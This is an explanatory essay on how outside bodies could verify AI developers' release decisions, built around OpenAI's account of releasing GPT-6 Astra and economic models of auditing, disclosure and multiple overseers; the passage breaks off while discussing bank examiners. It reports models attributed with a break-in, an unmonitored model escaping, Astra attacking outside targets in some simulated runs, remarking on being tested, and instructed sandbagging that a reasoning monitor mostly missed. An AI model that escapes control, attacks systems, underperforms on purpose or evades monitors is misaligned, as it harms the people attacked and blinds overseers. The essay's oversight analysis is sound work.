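# Can outside bodies verify AI developers' release decisions against their stated commitments?

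## What has to be checked when an AI developer releases a model?

After training a large AI model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make a release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. Since 2023, several of these companies have published promises about how they will make these decisions. A stated commitment is a published promise about what a developer will do before or after a release. Most of these commitments began as voluntary, though some laws now require developers to follow what they have published.

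Outsiders learn about release decisions mainly from three kinds of document. In a safety framework, a developer sets risk thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and names the safeguards each threshold requires. A system card is published with a model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a longer argument about the danger a developer's models pose, and outsiders sometimes review it.

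OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023 and revised it on 15 April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical when it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

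### From a threshold to a decision

Under the framework, staff first run automated tests on the model. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study, such as trials by human experts. The scores alone do not determine the group's decision, because it also considers how much it trusts the tests.

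If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, describe how well the safeguards work and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes other conditions. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Safeguards must be ready before a High model is released, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

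The group uses its judgement to interpret numbers twice, first to decide what the model can do and then to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A published test score lets an outsider follow this process only as far as the first judgement.

### Who delegates to whom

When a homeowner hires a builder, the owner is the principal, who hands over a task, and the builder is the agent, who carries it out. The builder usually knows more about the work than the owner does. If he finds damp behind the plaster and doesn't tell the owner, that is hidden information. If he leaves out a layer of insulation and closes up the wall, that is hidden action. For an AI model, an unfavourable test result that the company doesn't disclose is hidden information, and a test that staff cut short without telling anyone is hidden action.

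Checking a release involves a chain of principal-agent relationships. Citizens elect a legislature to protect them from risks they cannot judge for themselves. The legislature writes a law and gives a regulator the power to enforce it. The regulator relies on the company's board to see that the company meets its duties. The board supervises the executives, who direct the staff who run the tests and build the safeguards. Most of these bodies are therefore agents of someone above them and principals of someone below. The link between regulator and board is looser than the others, since the regulator does not appoint the board and the board has duties besides obeying the regulator.

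Staff at the bottom of this chain of authority learn about the model directly, while the people above them rely on reports that get shorter at each stage. A board member reads a summary of tests that she did not watch. A legislator may read only the public system card.

Outside evaluators, who are not part of the chain, include government institutes, research groups and security firms that test models. They usually cannot give a company orders, and they usually need its permission to test an unreleased model. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to its systems, records or staff. A developer may hold a redaction right, which lets it remove specified information from an evaluator's published report.

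### Four claims inside one

"The release kept the commitment" sounds like one statement. It contains four, and each needs different evidence:

1. The published rule was the one in force.
2. The developer took the steps it had promised.
3. The developer reported the evidence truthfully and in full.
4. The conclusion follows from the evidence.

Procedural compliance means the developer took the promised steps, under the rule that applied at the time. Substantive compliance means the evidence supports the conclusion that the model is as safe as promised. A developer can hold every review on schedule and still release a model whose safeguards fail, or skip a review and release a model that turns out to be harmless. Truthful and full reporting matters for both kinds of compliance, because outsiders learn about the steps and the results largely from the developer.

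Records can often settle a procedural question, such as whether a meeting took place. Answering the substantive question requires the test results and people competent to interpret them, and those people may still disagree.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how, in practice, some of the four claims can hold when others don't. The background is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of its own models, which it had been testing internally in a state where they were less likely to refuse cyber requests. OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

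The chronology of the release starts with OpenAI's statement of 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

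OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also said that before the break-in it had not monitored every training and testing run in which a model used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the model that escaped had no monitoring at all. This gap in monitoring was hidden action, because outsiders could hardly have found it before OpenAI disclosed it.

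On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post introducing the coming release, that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical cyber threshold. It based that finding on benchmarks and on trials by its own experts. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert trials it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

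On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, which it described as its most capable broadly deployed model, with restrictions on the strongest cyber functions. A small group of testers had first access to advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to expand access for vetted defenders afterwards through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept attack under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access, so anyone who checks this release has to check who gets which version.

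### What an outsider could see on release day

An outside body first has to check which rule was in force. An outsider could confirm that the definition of Critical cyber ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 matches the one in the system card almost word for word. It is harder to tell whether that text was still the whole rule. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and in August 2026 the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), cites the framework without a version number or date.

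The version matters because, under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical cyber level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described many safeguards in August and September, but the public statements do not establish whether those descriptions amounted to that standard or, if so, from what day. Some work on Astra continued after 7 August under the stricter controls. On a lenient reading, this was allowed because "cannot rule out" is not yet a finding that the model is Critical, and the safeguards were in place by the time OpenAI made that finding. A stricter reader would want the standard in writing before any further training. OpenAI knew whether its Safety Advisory Group had approved a Critical standard and, if so, when and in what form.

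A framework can also change in other ways. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any such adjustment, so outsiders can at least look for that acknowledgement. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers and update procedure, which it describes as focused on specific regulatory obligations. A checker therefore has to establish which document contains each commitment.

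The system card gives an outline of the promised steps. In it, OpenAI writes that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders could not read the recommendation, see whether anyone dissented, or learn what the board's committee had asked. The framework does, however, entitle employees to request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material.

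Outside testers supply some independent confirmation. The card includes findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. It also includes work by the security firm Irregular and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Their involvement is good evidence that testing took place but weaker evidence that it was thorough, since Apollo had three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It would also be difficult to show that OpenAI had broken a promise about outside testing, because the framework commits it to such testing only where the company judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

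The card includes unflattering results that a company trying to hide problems would be unlikely to publish, which is some evidence of OpenAI's candour, but they don't show that its account is complete. UK AISI put Astra in simulated cyber exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model took malicious actions against outside targets, such as attacks on open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled access out more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI also reports that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it deliberately underperformed on tests and hid it. OpenAI describes the safeguards section as a public summary of the internal report, with details that might help attackers left out, and the framework also allows the company to redact or summarise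 to protect intellectual property. Outsiders had no list of all the tests that staff ran, so they could not tell whether any had gone unreported.

Later edits to the card show how much a reader on 3 September had to take on trust. On 9 September OpenAI removed a comparison chart and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. The release did not depend on that benchmark, but a reader could not have traced the mistake to its cause from the published table, as OpenAI could from its own records.

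The last thing to check is the conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI treats the model's own good behaviour as the main protection against unauthorised actions and monitoring as a second layer. The published evidence for good behaviour is substantial. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misconduct 34 times, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also never tried to attack decoy targets that Sol had attacked in 55.4% of tests. But Astra often remarks in its reasoning that it may be under test. Apollo saw this in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these remarks and the short time it had, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misconduct in its own tests substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

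Monitoring only partly fills the gap. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to evade detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for the older model. OpenAI answers that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and that a monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every successful attack on the decoys. This reply is reasonable for blatant attacks but less convincing for quiet misconduct that resembles an honest mistake.

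OpenAI has not stated a numerical standard for judging whether all this adds up to "sufficiently". The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough at the High level. In the 1 September post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gave no pass mark. The figure covers only one layer of protection, so it could be ample or too low depending on what the other layers catch. Under the framework, staff set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and put an estimate of the remaining risk in the Safeguards Report. An outsider would need both the thresholds and the estimate to test the company's conclusion, rather than just form an opinion of the published evidence.

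## Why is a release decision hard to check for someone who knows less than the developer?

Only OpenAI could look up the thresholds and the risk estimate behind its decision on Astra. Outsiders could ask the company, but a company that wants to release a model has a stake in the answer. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly by looking at lenders, insurers, managers and salesmen. The classic papers do not concern AI, but they explain why checking is hard and what would have to be true to make it easier.

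### Paying to see what the other side knows

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a case in which an outsider can learn the truth, but only at a cost. In one reading of his model, an investor puts money into a firm whose earnings depend on luck, and only the firm sees what it has earned. An audit would always show the investor the true figure, but it uses up some of the firm's money. Before anyone knows the earnings, the two sides agree when an audit will take place and what the firm will pay in each case.

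Suppose a firm and its investor agree that the payment will rise with earnings and that nobody will audit. The firm will then always report the earnings that require the smallest payment. The payment without an audit therefore has to be a fixed sum. The firm can pay less only if it submits to an audit, which it will do only when the reduced payment plus the cost of the audit is less than the fixed sum. Townsend showed that, under some further assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, the best contract of this type requires an audit when earnings are below a cut-off and not otherwise. An ordinary loan works in much the same way. If a firm owes 50 and earns 80, it pays the 50 without an audit. If it earns 30, it defaults and is audited.

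An outsider with a limited budget should check the claims that reduce the claimant's obligations. A safety framework requires more safeguards for more dangerous models, so claiming that a model is below the threshold is like reporting a low income to the tax authority. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, it added to its own obligations, so an outsider had less reason to doubt the announcement (though a company may also like to advertise a powerful model). OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were sufficient deserved closer scrutiny because it cleared the way for release.

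Townsend then showed that an audit does not have to follow every low claim. In his simple case with two levels of earnings, a firm that falsely claims the low level forfeits everything if it is audited. That threat would keep the firm honest even if an audit were slightly less than certain. The two sides can therefore leave some audits to chance, and the saving makes the firm better off without hurting the investor. If losing everything would be infinitely bad for the firm, the chance of an audit can fall almost to zero. Townsend mentioned bank and tax audits as checks whose timing or targets are partly random.

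All this assumes that the audit is never wrong. But an outsider who pays to examine an AI model gets test results, which may not reveal what the model can do.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

A body may have the right to stop a release but little influence over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They give the example of shareholders who have limited control over a board, which top executives may dominate.

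In their model a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical at first. Some of the projects would be bad enough that neither party would want to pick one blindly. Each party can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. A principal who has learned the facts picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If she has learned nothing and the agent makes a proposal, she does best to accept it, because their interests overlap enough for the proposal to be worth something to her on average. The model expresses this overlap as α, the share of B that she can expect when the agent chooses. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

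E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the principal is a regulator who learns enough to judge for herself in 10% of cases, while the company knows what it needs in 90%. Let B be 100 and α be 0.6, so her own choice is worth 100 to her and the company's proposal is worth 60 on average. She makes her own choice in 10% of cases, the company's proposal goes through in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and nothing happens in the remaining 9% because neither side knows enough. Her expected payoff is 58.6 (10 + 48.6), compared with 10 if she rejected every proposal she could not assess. She is therefore right to approve those proposals, even though the company in effect decides about eight times as often as she does.

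This conclusion depends on the company's preferred proposal being tolerable for the public. If some proposals would do serious harm, approving everything may be worse than approving nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole discuss such a case, in which an uninformed principal can use her veto by approving only after the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. This evidence must be what they call hard information, which the recipient can verify once she sees it. By the same logic, a regulator who cannot judge a model herself could withhold approval until she sees such evidence about the worst outcomes. In AI safety, though, much of the relevant evidence is soft, since it consists of expert judgement about what a set of tests means.

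Overload and urgency both shift real authority towards the agent. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, so she endorses more proposals that she would have rejected if she had investigated them. Aghion and Tirole study urgency using a product that will become obsolete on a known date, so that each day of investigation costs a day of profit. The shorter the product's life, the sooner the principal stops investigating, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without investigating at all. An AI model that a rival may soon overtake is such a product. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, which suggests how short an investigation can become, although Apollo had no power to approve or refuse the release.

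The principal's right to overrule can also make the agent less open. Aghion and Tirole suppose that the agent holds some early information that would make the principal's investigation easier. If she investigates more, she is more likely to overrule him. He therefore passes the information on only if β, the share of his best outcome that he can expect when she chooses, is greater than e, his own chance of being informed. An agent who knows a great deal and whose interests differ from the principal's will keep the information to himself. An agent who has the final say can share it without the risk of being overruled, and he may benefit from what the principal finds when his own search has failed.

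A developer might therefore tell an outside tester who has no veto things it would not volunteer to a regulator who has one. Aghion and Tirole doubt that an agent with the final say would always be so open once money is involved, and a developer may also hold back for fear of bad publicity or lawsuits. Still, the argument suggests that a regulator with a veto should have a legal right to the developer's records, because she cannot rely on the developer to volunteer them.

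### Should silence count as bad news?

There is a more hopeful argument that an outsider may not need to force anyone to disclose. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who knows several facts about his product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can reveal or conceal each fact but can't lie about it, perhaps because the buyer could test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Grossman, whose *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* appeared in 1981.

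Suppose that AI models come in five equally common safety grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that each developer knows its own model's grade. If every developer stays silent, an outsider will assume the average grade, 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 do better by publishing their grade. The silent developers then have grades 1 to 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 also publish. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so developers with a 2 publish as well. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so the outsider can infer that a silent developer's model is a 1.

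Milgrom's proof reaches the same result without going through the steps. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never lets the buyer's estimate of a product fall below the truth. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is also right on average across all products. If the buyer's estimates are never too low and are right on average, they can't be too high for any product either. The salesman gains nothing by hiding a fact, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

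According to Milgrom, this requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something. He writes that the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders could not verify such a statement about Astra because they had no list of the tests OpenAI's staff had run.

Suppose that only half of 100 developers have tested their models, and that outsiders cannot tell which half. The 50 untested models have an average grade of 3, and among the 50 tested ones, each of the five grades occurs ten times. If the tested developers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, they join the 50 untested ones in a silent group of 70, whose average grade is about 2.6. A developer with a 3 still prefers to publish, but one with a 2 is better off staying silent, so the bad results stay hidden among developers that have no result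 to report. A developer that expects a bad grade may also prefer not to run the test.

Confidentiality also makes a release decision hard to check. OpenAI left some details out of Astra's system card because they might help attackers, which is a legitimate reason. But an outsider who accepts every omission that a company attributes to security lets less careful companies conceal problems, while treating every omission as an admission of fault would be unfair to careful ones.

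A reader's time is limited too. In a second version of the sales game, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, say three out of ten. Milgrom showed that the salesman may then always report the three most favourable. A sensible buyer therefore assumes that each of the other seven is no better than the worst of those three. He isn't fooled on average, but he no longer learns everything. A legislator who reads a two-page summary of a long system card is in much the same position.

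Readers may not draw an inference from silence even when it ought to be informative. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information and receivers then acted on what they had or had not been told. They also asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

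On average, senders in the laboratory correctly predicted how receivers would react to their silence, so staying silent was not simply a mistake. Regulators have experience and staff, and may be warier than laboratory players. But receivers in an experiment can learn after each round what the sender was hiding. Regulators seldom get such feedback on AI releases, and may never find out what a developer left out of a system card.

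Withheld results would be easier to spot if developers had to register their planned tests before running them. An outsider could then compare the register with the published results and ask about any gaps. This would not reveal unregistered tests, but it would bring the outsider closer to the position of the buyer in Milgrom's first version.

### When a breach does not pay

A developer that expects to get away with a breach may still commit one, so an overseer also has to consider incentives. A simple inspection game shows what deterrence requires. Suppose that a company gains an amount g by breaking a commitment, for example by skipping a promised round of tests and releasing a model a month early. An inspector examines the release with probability q. If she examines it and there has been a breach, she detects it with probability d, and the company pays a penalty F. The company keeps its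 gain either way. On average, a breach brings it

g − q × d × F.

Compliance brings it zero in this comparison. A breach therefore does not pay when

q × d × F > g.

The chance of inspection times the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain from the breach. The numbers in this table are invented, and the company gains $50 million from it in every row.

| Chance of inspection | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does the breach pay? |
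|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | $200 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 100% | 40% | $200 million | $80 million | No |
| 25% | 40% | $600 million | $60 million | No |
| 100% | 20% | $200 million | $40 million | Yes |

In the last row, the inspector checks every release, but the company still profits from a breach because she misses four in five. Where a law caps the fine, doing more inspections of poor quality may never be enough to deter a breach. The inspector also has to estimate g, which the company knows better than she does. Being first to market may be worth far more than $50 million, so a penalty that usually deters breaches may fail when competitors are close to releasing.

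A developer that breaks a commitment may be fined, lose customers or have staff resign. These penalties follow only if someone finds the breach and other people believe the finding.

The condition treats the frequency of inspection as fixed, although inspectors have their own costs and priorities. If the company were certain to comply, an inspector who could decide case by case would save money by not inspecting, and the company would then have a reason to breach. In the standard solution, the company breaches just often enough to leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and she inspects just often enough to leave the company indifferent between complying and breaching. Suppose that an inspection costs her $2 million and detects 40% of breaches, and that catching a breach is worth $100 million to her. She is indifferent when the chance of a breach is 5%, since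 0.05 × 0.4 × $100 million is $2 million.

The fine does not appear in that calculation. With a gain of $50 million and a fine of $200 million, she inspects 62.5% of releases. If the legislature doubles the fine, she needs to inspect only about 31% to keep the company indifferent, and the breach rate stays at 5%. This stylised result assumes that she can change her mind about inspecting before every release. The parties in Townsend's model avoid the problem by setting the chance of an audit in advance. A law that fixes a minimum inspection rate would commit a regulator in the same way, and a higher fine would then deter breaches more strongly.

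### What a clean report is worth

How reassured should an outsider be when the inspector finds nothing? Suppose that 20 out of 100 releases involve a breach, and that the review never raises a false alarm, so all 80 compliant releases receive a clean report.

If the review catches 30% of breaches, it finds 6 of the 20 and misses 14. There are then 94 clean reports, and 14 of them are wrong. The chance of a breach after a clean report is 14/94, or about 15%, compared with 20% before anyone looked. If the review catches 80%, it finds 16 and misses 4. That leaves 84 clean reports with 4 wrong ones among them, and the chance falls to about 5%. In general, with a prior chance p of a breach and a catch rate c, the chance that remains is

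p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c).

A clean report from the weaker review might use the same words as one from the stronger review. The weaker review also produces more clean reports, 94 against 84, so a developer that can choose its reviewer and cares only about the headline result will prefer the weaker review.

An outsider therefore needs to know the reviewer's catch rate, but usually doesn't. To measure it, someone would have to count the breaches that the review missed, which nobody has found. The reviewer's record of past findings is not enough to work it out. A reviewer who has found 6 breaches in 100 releases may have caught 30% of 20 breaches, or 80% of seven or eight. In the first case about 15% of the reviewer's clean reports are wrong, and in the second fewer than 2% are.

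Reviewers can partly test their methods by planting faults and counting how many they catch. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor this way, with researchers telling Astra to underperform. The monitor did far worse on Astra than on the older model, so a catch rate measured on one model may be a poor guide to the rate on the next. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. For example, a review team that finds every test log its colleagues hid as an exercise could still miss an executive's efforts to make sure that no log existed.

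An outsider who is unsure of the catch rate can at least use a range. If she thinks catch rates of 30% and 80% are equally likely, the remaining chance of a breach is about 10%, the same as for their average of 55%. She should be suspicious of anyone who offers the 5% figure without saying how they know the review was strong.

### When the developer does not know either

In these economic models, the informed party knows the truth or can learn it with effort. Townsend's firm has seen its earnings, and Milgrom's salesman knows his product. An AI developer knows which tests its staff ran, what the scores were, who objected and when the leadership approved the release. But it may not know whether its AI model is safe. OpenAI, for example, had doubts about whether it could detect deliberate underperformance by Astra. In that case, even an auditor with all the company's files would share its uncertainty.

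The models therefore fit procedural compliance much better than substantive compliance. Aghion and Tirole contrast their own model with monitoring models, in which both parties know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, and closer monitoring makes the agent behave better. In their own model, nobody knows at the outset which project is best, and closer supervision can discourage the agent from finding out because the principal may overrule him anyway. A promise to run a certain test before release resembles the monitoring cases, since anyone can say what a breach would be, and stricter checking will probably increase compliance. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm is closer to the choice among unknown projects. An overseer who second-guesses every judgement under that promise may make the company's staff less curious, although this is an analogy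 and nobody has measured the effect in AI companies.

Honest error and concealment also need different checks. In the earlier example of 100 releases, 20 might rest on a false conclusion that the model is safe enough (these numbers are also invented). In 5 of those the company knew of contrary evidence and hid it, and in the other 15 it was honestly mistaken. A review that compares internal records with the published account catches 4 of the 5 concealed cases but none of the honest mistakes, because in those the records and the account agree. With 96 releases passing, the share with concealment falls from 5% to about 1%, but the share with a false conclusion falls only from 20% to about 17%, so the public is not much safer.

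Finding the 15 honest mistakes takes new evidence, from tests the company did not think of or from people who interpret the same results differently. More access to company files would help only indirectly, by showing a tester what the company had not checked. Even then, an outside tester may miss the same problems as the developer, especially if both rely on the same benchmarks and the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

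Penalties also work differently for concealment and honest mistakes. A large enough expected penalty can deter a company from concealing something, but a company doesn't choose to be mistaken, only how hard to look for dangers. Penalizing every wrong conclusion gives it a reason to test more carefully before release, but also a reason to hide what it learns afterwards. Penalizing it only when it knew of the danger gives it a reason to avoid finding out. It seems better to attach the heaviest penalties to things the company controls, such as omitted tests and incomplete reports, and to treat prompt admissions of error leniently. The overseer would still have to specify beforehand how much testing is enough.

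An overseer can't tell from a failure alone whether the developer made an honest mistake or knew about the fault at release. Nothing in OpenAI's correction of Astra's health benchmark scores suggests that the error was anything but a mistake, but a company that had known about the fault on release day could have published the same correction with the same explanation. To distinguish the two cases, an outsider would need dated records of what the staff knew, or testimony from someone who was there.

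## Does having more overseers make checking more likely?

A check may not become more likely as more overseers take an interest. Getting dated records or testimony from an unwilling company takes lawyers, engineers and a willingness to enter a dispute, but many bodies would benefit from the result, including regulators, legislatures and foreign governments. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group may fail to supply something all its members want, because each member benefits whether or not he helps to provide it.

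Suppose a regulator hires specialists, spends a year on a developer's records and publishes its findings. Every other overseer can read the report for free, but only the regulator pays for the specialists and comes into conflict with the developer, which may go to court or become less helpful on other matters.

Olson also described how groups can overcome this problem. One member may gain so much that acting alone is still worthwhile, or the group may offer contributors something that others don't get. For example, a legislator who exposes a breach gets publicity that colleagues who only read the findings don't.

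### Waiting for someone else to check

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied a game in which one person's effort is enough for the whole group. Each member would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like someone else to do it.

Applied to a release decision, the game has n overseers. A check is worth b to each of them and costs c, which is less than b, to whoever carries it out. Suppose that each overseer decides separately and stays out with the same probability x. If she checks, she gets b − c for certain. If she stays out, she gets b unless all the others stay out too, so she can expect b × (1 − xⁿ⁻¹). She will leave the choice to chance only if the two amounts are equal, which means that xⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that all n overseers stay out is xⁿ, or

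(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The table shows the result when a check costs 0.3 of what it is worth to each overseer.

| Overseers | Chance that a given overseer checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 16% |
| 6 | 21% | 24% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |

Adding an overseer makes a check less likely, because it makes the others less willing to check, and this outweighs the chance that the new overseer will. As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks rises toward 30%. The group also wastes effort, since with six overseers, two or more check the same release about 38% of the time. Each overseer's expected payoff is 0.7b, the same as if it always did the check itself, so on average it gains nothing from having the others.

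These figures assume that the overseers are identical, cannot coordinate, and all randomise in the same way, and that one check is enough. Guha (2020) notes that the game also has solutions in which one overseer volunteers and the rest do not. If the overseers agree in advance who will check, the chance that nobody checks falls to zero, because the chosen overseer knows that nobody will replace her and so has no reason to back out.

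People don't follow the formula closely either. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. Their willingness to volunteer neither rose nor fell steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. Regulators, unlike these players, have legal duties and can be blamed by name, so the percentages in the table are best read as an illustration of the incentive to wait.

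The incentive also changes if volunteers can share the work. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the burden of volunteering falls steeply as more people volunteer. If that burden is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to do the job. This might apply to overseers who pool their engineers.

### Better audits can mean fewer audits

Unlike volunteering in Diekmann's game, which always succeeds, an audit may find nothing. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) modelled two congressional committees that oversee one agency. The agency knows the minimum cost of its project, but the committees do not. Either committee can pay for an audit, which reveals that cost with some probability, and both committees learn the result.

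Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit is sure to succeed, costs 15 and is worth 10 to each of two committees. It is worth 20 to them together, but neither will pay 15 to get 10. The committees in this model want the same thing from the agency, so the only reason the audit doesn't happen is that there are two of them. If the committee that pays also gets publicity worth 6, it will go ahead with the audit.

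More effective audits can make the truth less likely to come out and leave the committees worse off. Suppose learning the truth is worth 100 to each committee, and an audit costs 22 and succeeds 60% of the time. A second audit raises the chance that somebody learns the truth from 60% to 84%. That increase is worth 24 to the committee that pays for it, so both committees audit. If the success rate rises to 70%, a second audit would raise the chance from 70% to 91%. That increase is worth only 21, so only one committee audits. The chance of learning the truth therefore falls from 84% to 70%, and the committees' joint gain after costs falls from 124 to 118. Two of the better audits would have given them 138.

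Gailmard also found that making oversight a larger part of the committees' work widens the range of costs at which they audit too little. Both committees then value an audit more, but each still ignores the other's gain when deciding whether to audit. The remedies he discusses include bargains between committees, repeated dealings, and a legislative leadership that makes members do their share.

He suggests that the model could, with some changes, describe several regulators watching a firm. Confidentiality would then matter because if one regulator may not share what it learns from an AI developer, the others can't free ride on its work. They have to repeat the work themselves or do without the knowledge.

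### Overseers with different aims

Overseers may also disagree about what the developer should do. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, studied several principals who separately offer rewards to one agent and cannot observe what the agent does. One of their examples is a firm that answers to several levels of government. The agent responds only to the total of what the principals offer, so opposing offers can cancel each other out. Suppose a security agency will fine a developer $10 million for publishing details of a model's cyber abilities, and a consumer regulator will fine it $10 million for leaving them out. The developer loses the same amount either way, so it can publish whichever version it prefers.

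In the model, the principals as a group never overpay for the conduct they get, but they may get the wrong conduct. Separate principals can get the ideal result at the ideal cost whenever a united principal could. But if hidden conduct would cause losses even for a united principal, poor coordination among separate principals generally adds to those losses.

In Gailmard's model, the loss can grow even when the overseers have the same aims. An agency can exaggerate the difficulty of its task to get more generous terms. A single overseer who can't check this will settle for somewhat less effort, because demanding more would mean overpaying agencies that exaggerate. Two separate overseers each make that reduction and ignore the harm to the other. If the ideal level of effort is 10 and a single uninformed overseer would settle for 8, two would get 6 in the simplest version of the model. If an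 audit reveals the true difficulty, the two can get the full 10. A successful check is worth more when there are several overseers, even though each has less reason to pay for it.

An agent with several overseers may also be able to choose among them. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that adding overseers for the US intelligence agencies has weakened oversight. He says that overseers neglect their duties when there are too many of them, and that the agencies "forum shop" for the one most likely to give them what they want. His argument draws on principal-agent theory. Agencies also differ in other ways, so isolating the effect of the number of overseers would take a better comparison.

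### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

Under a 1994 US law, federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank under the same rules. The timetable was fixed in advance, so the timing of federal exams did not depend on whether a bank was in trouble.

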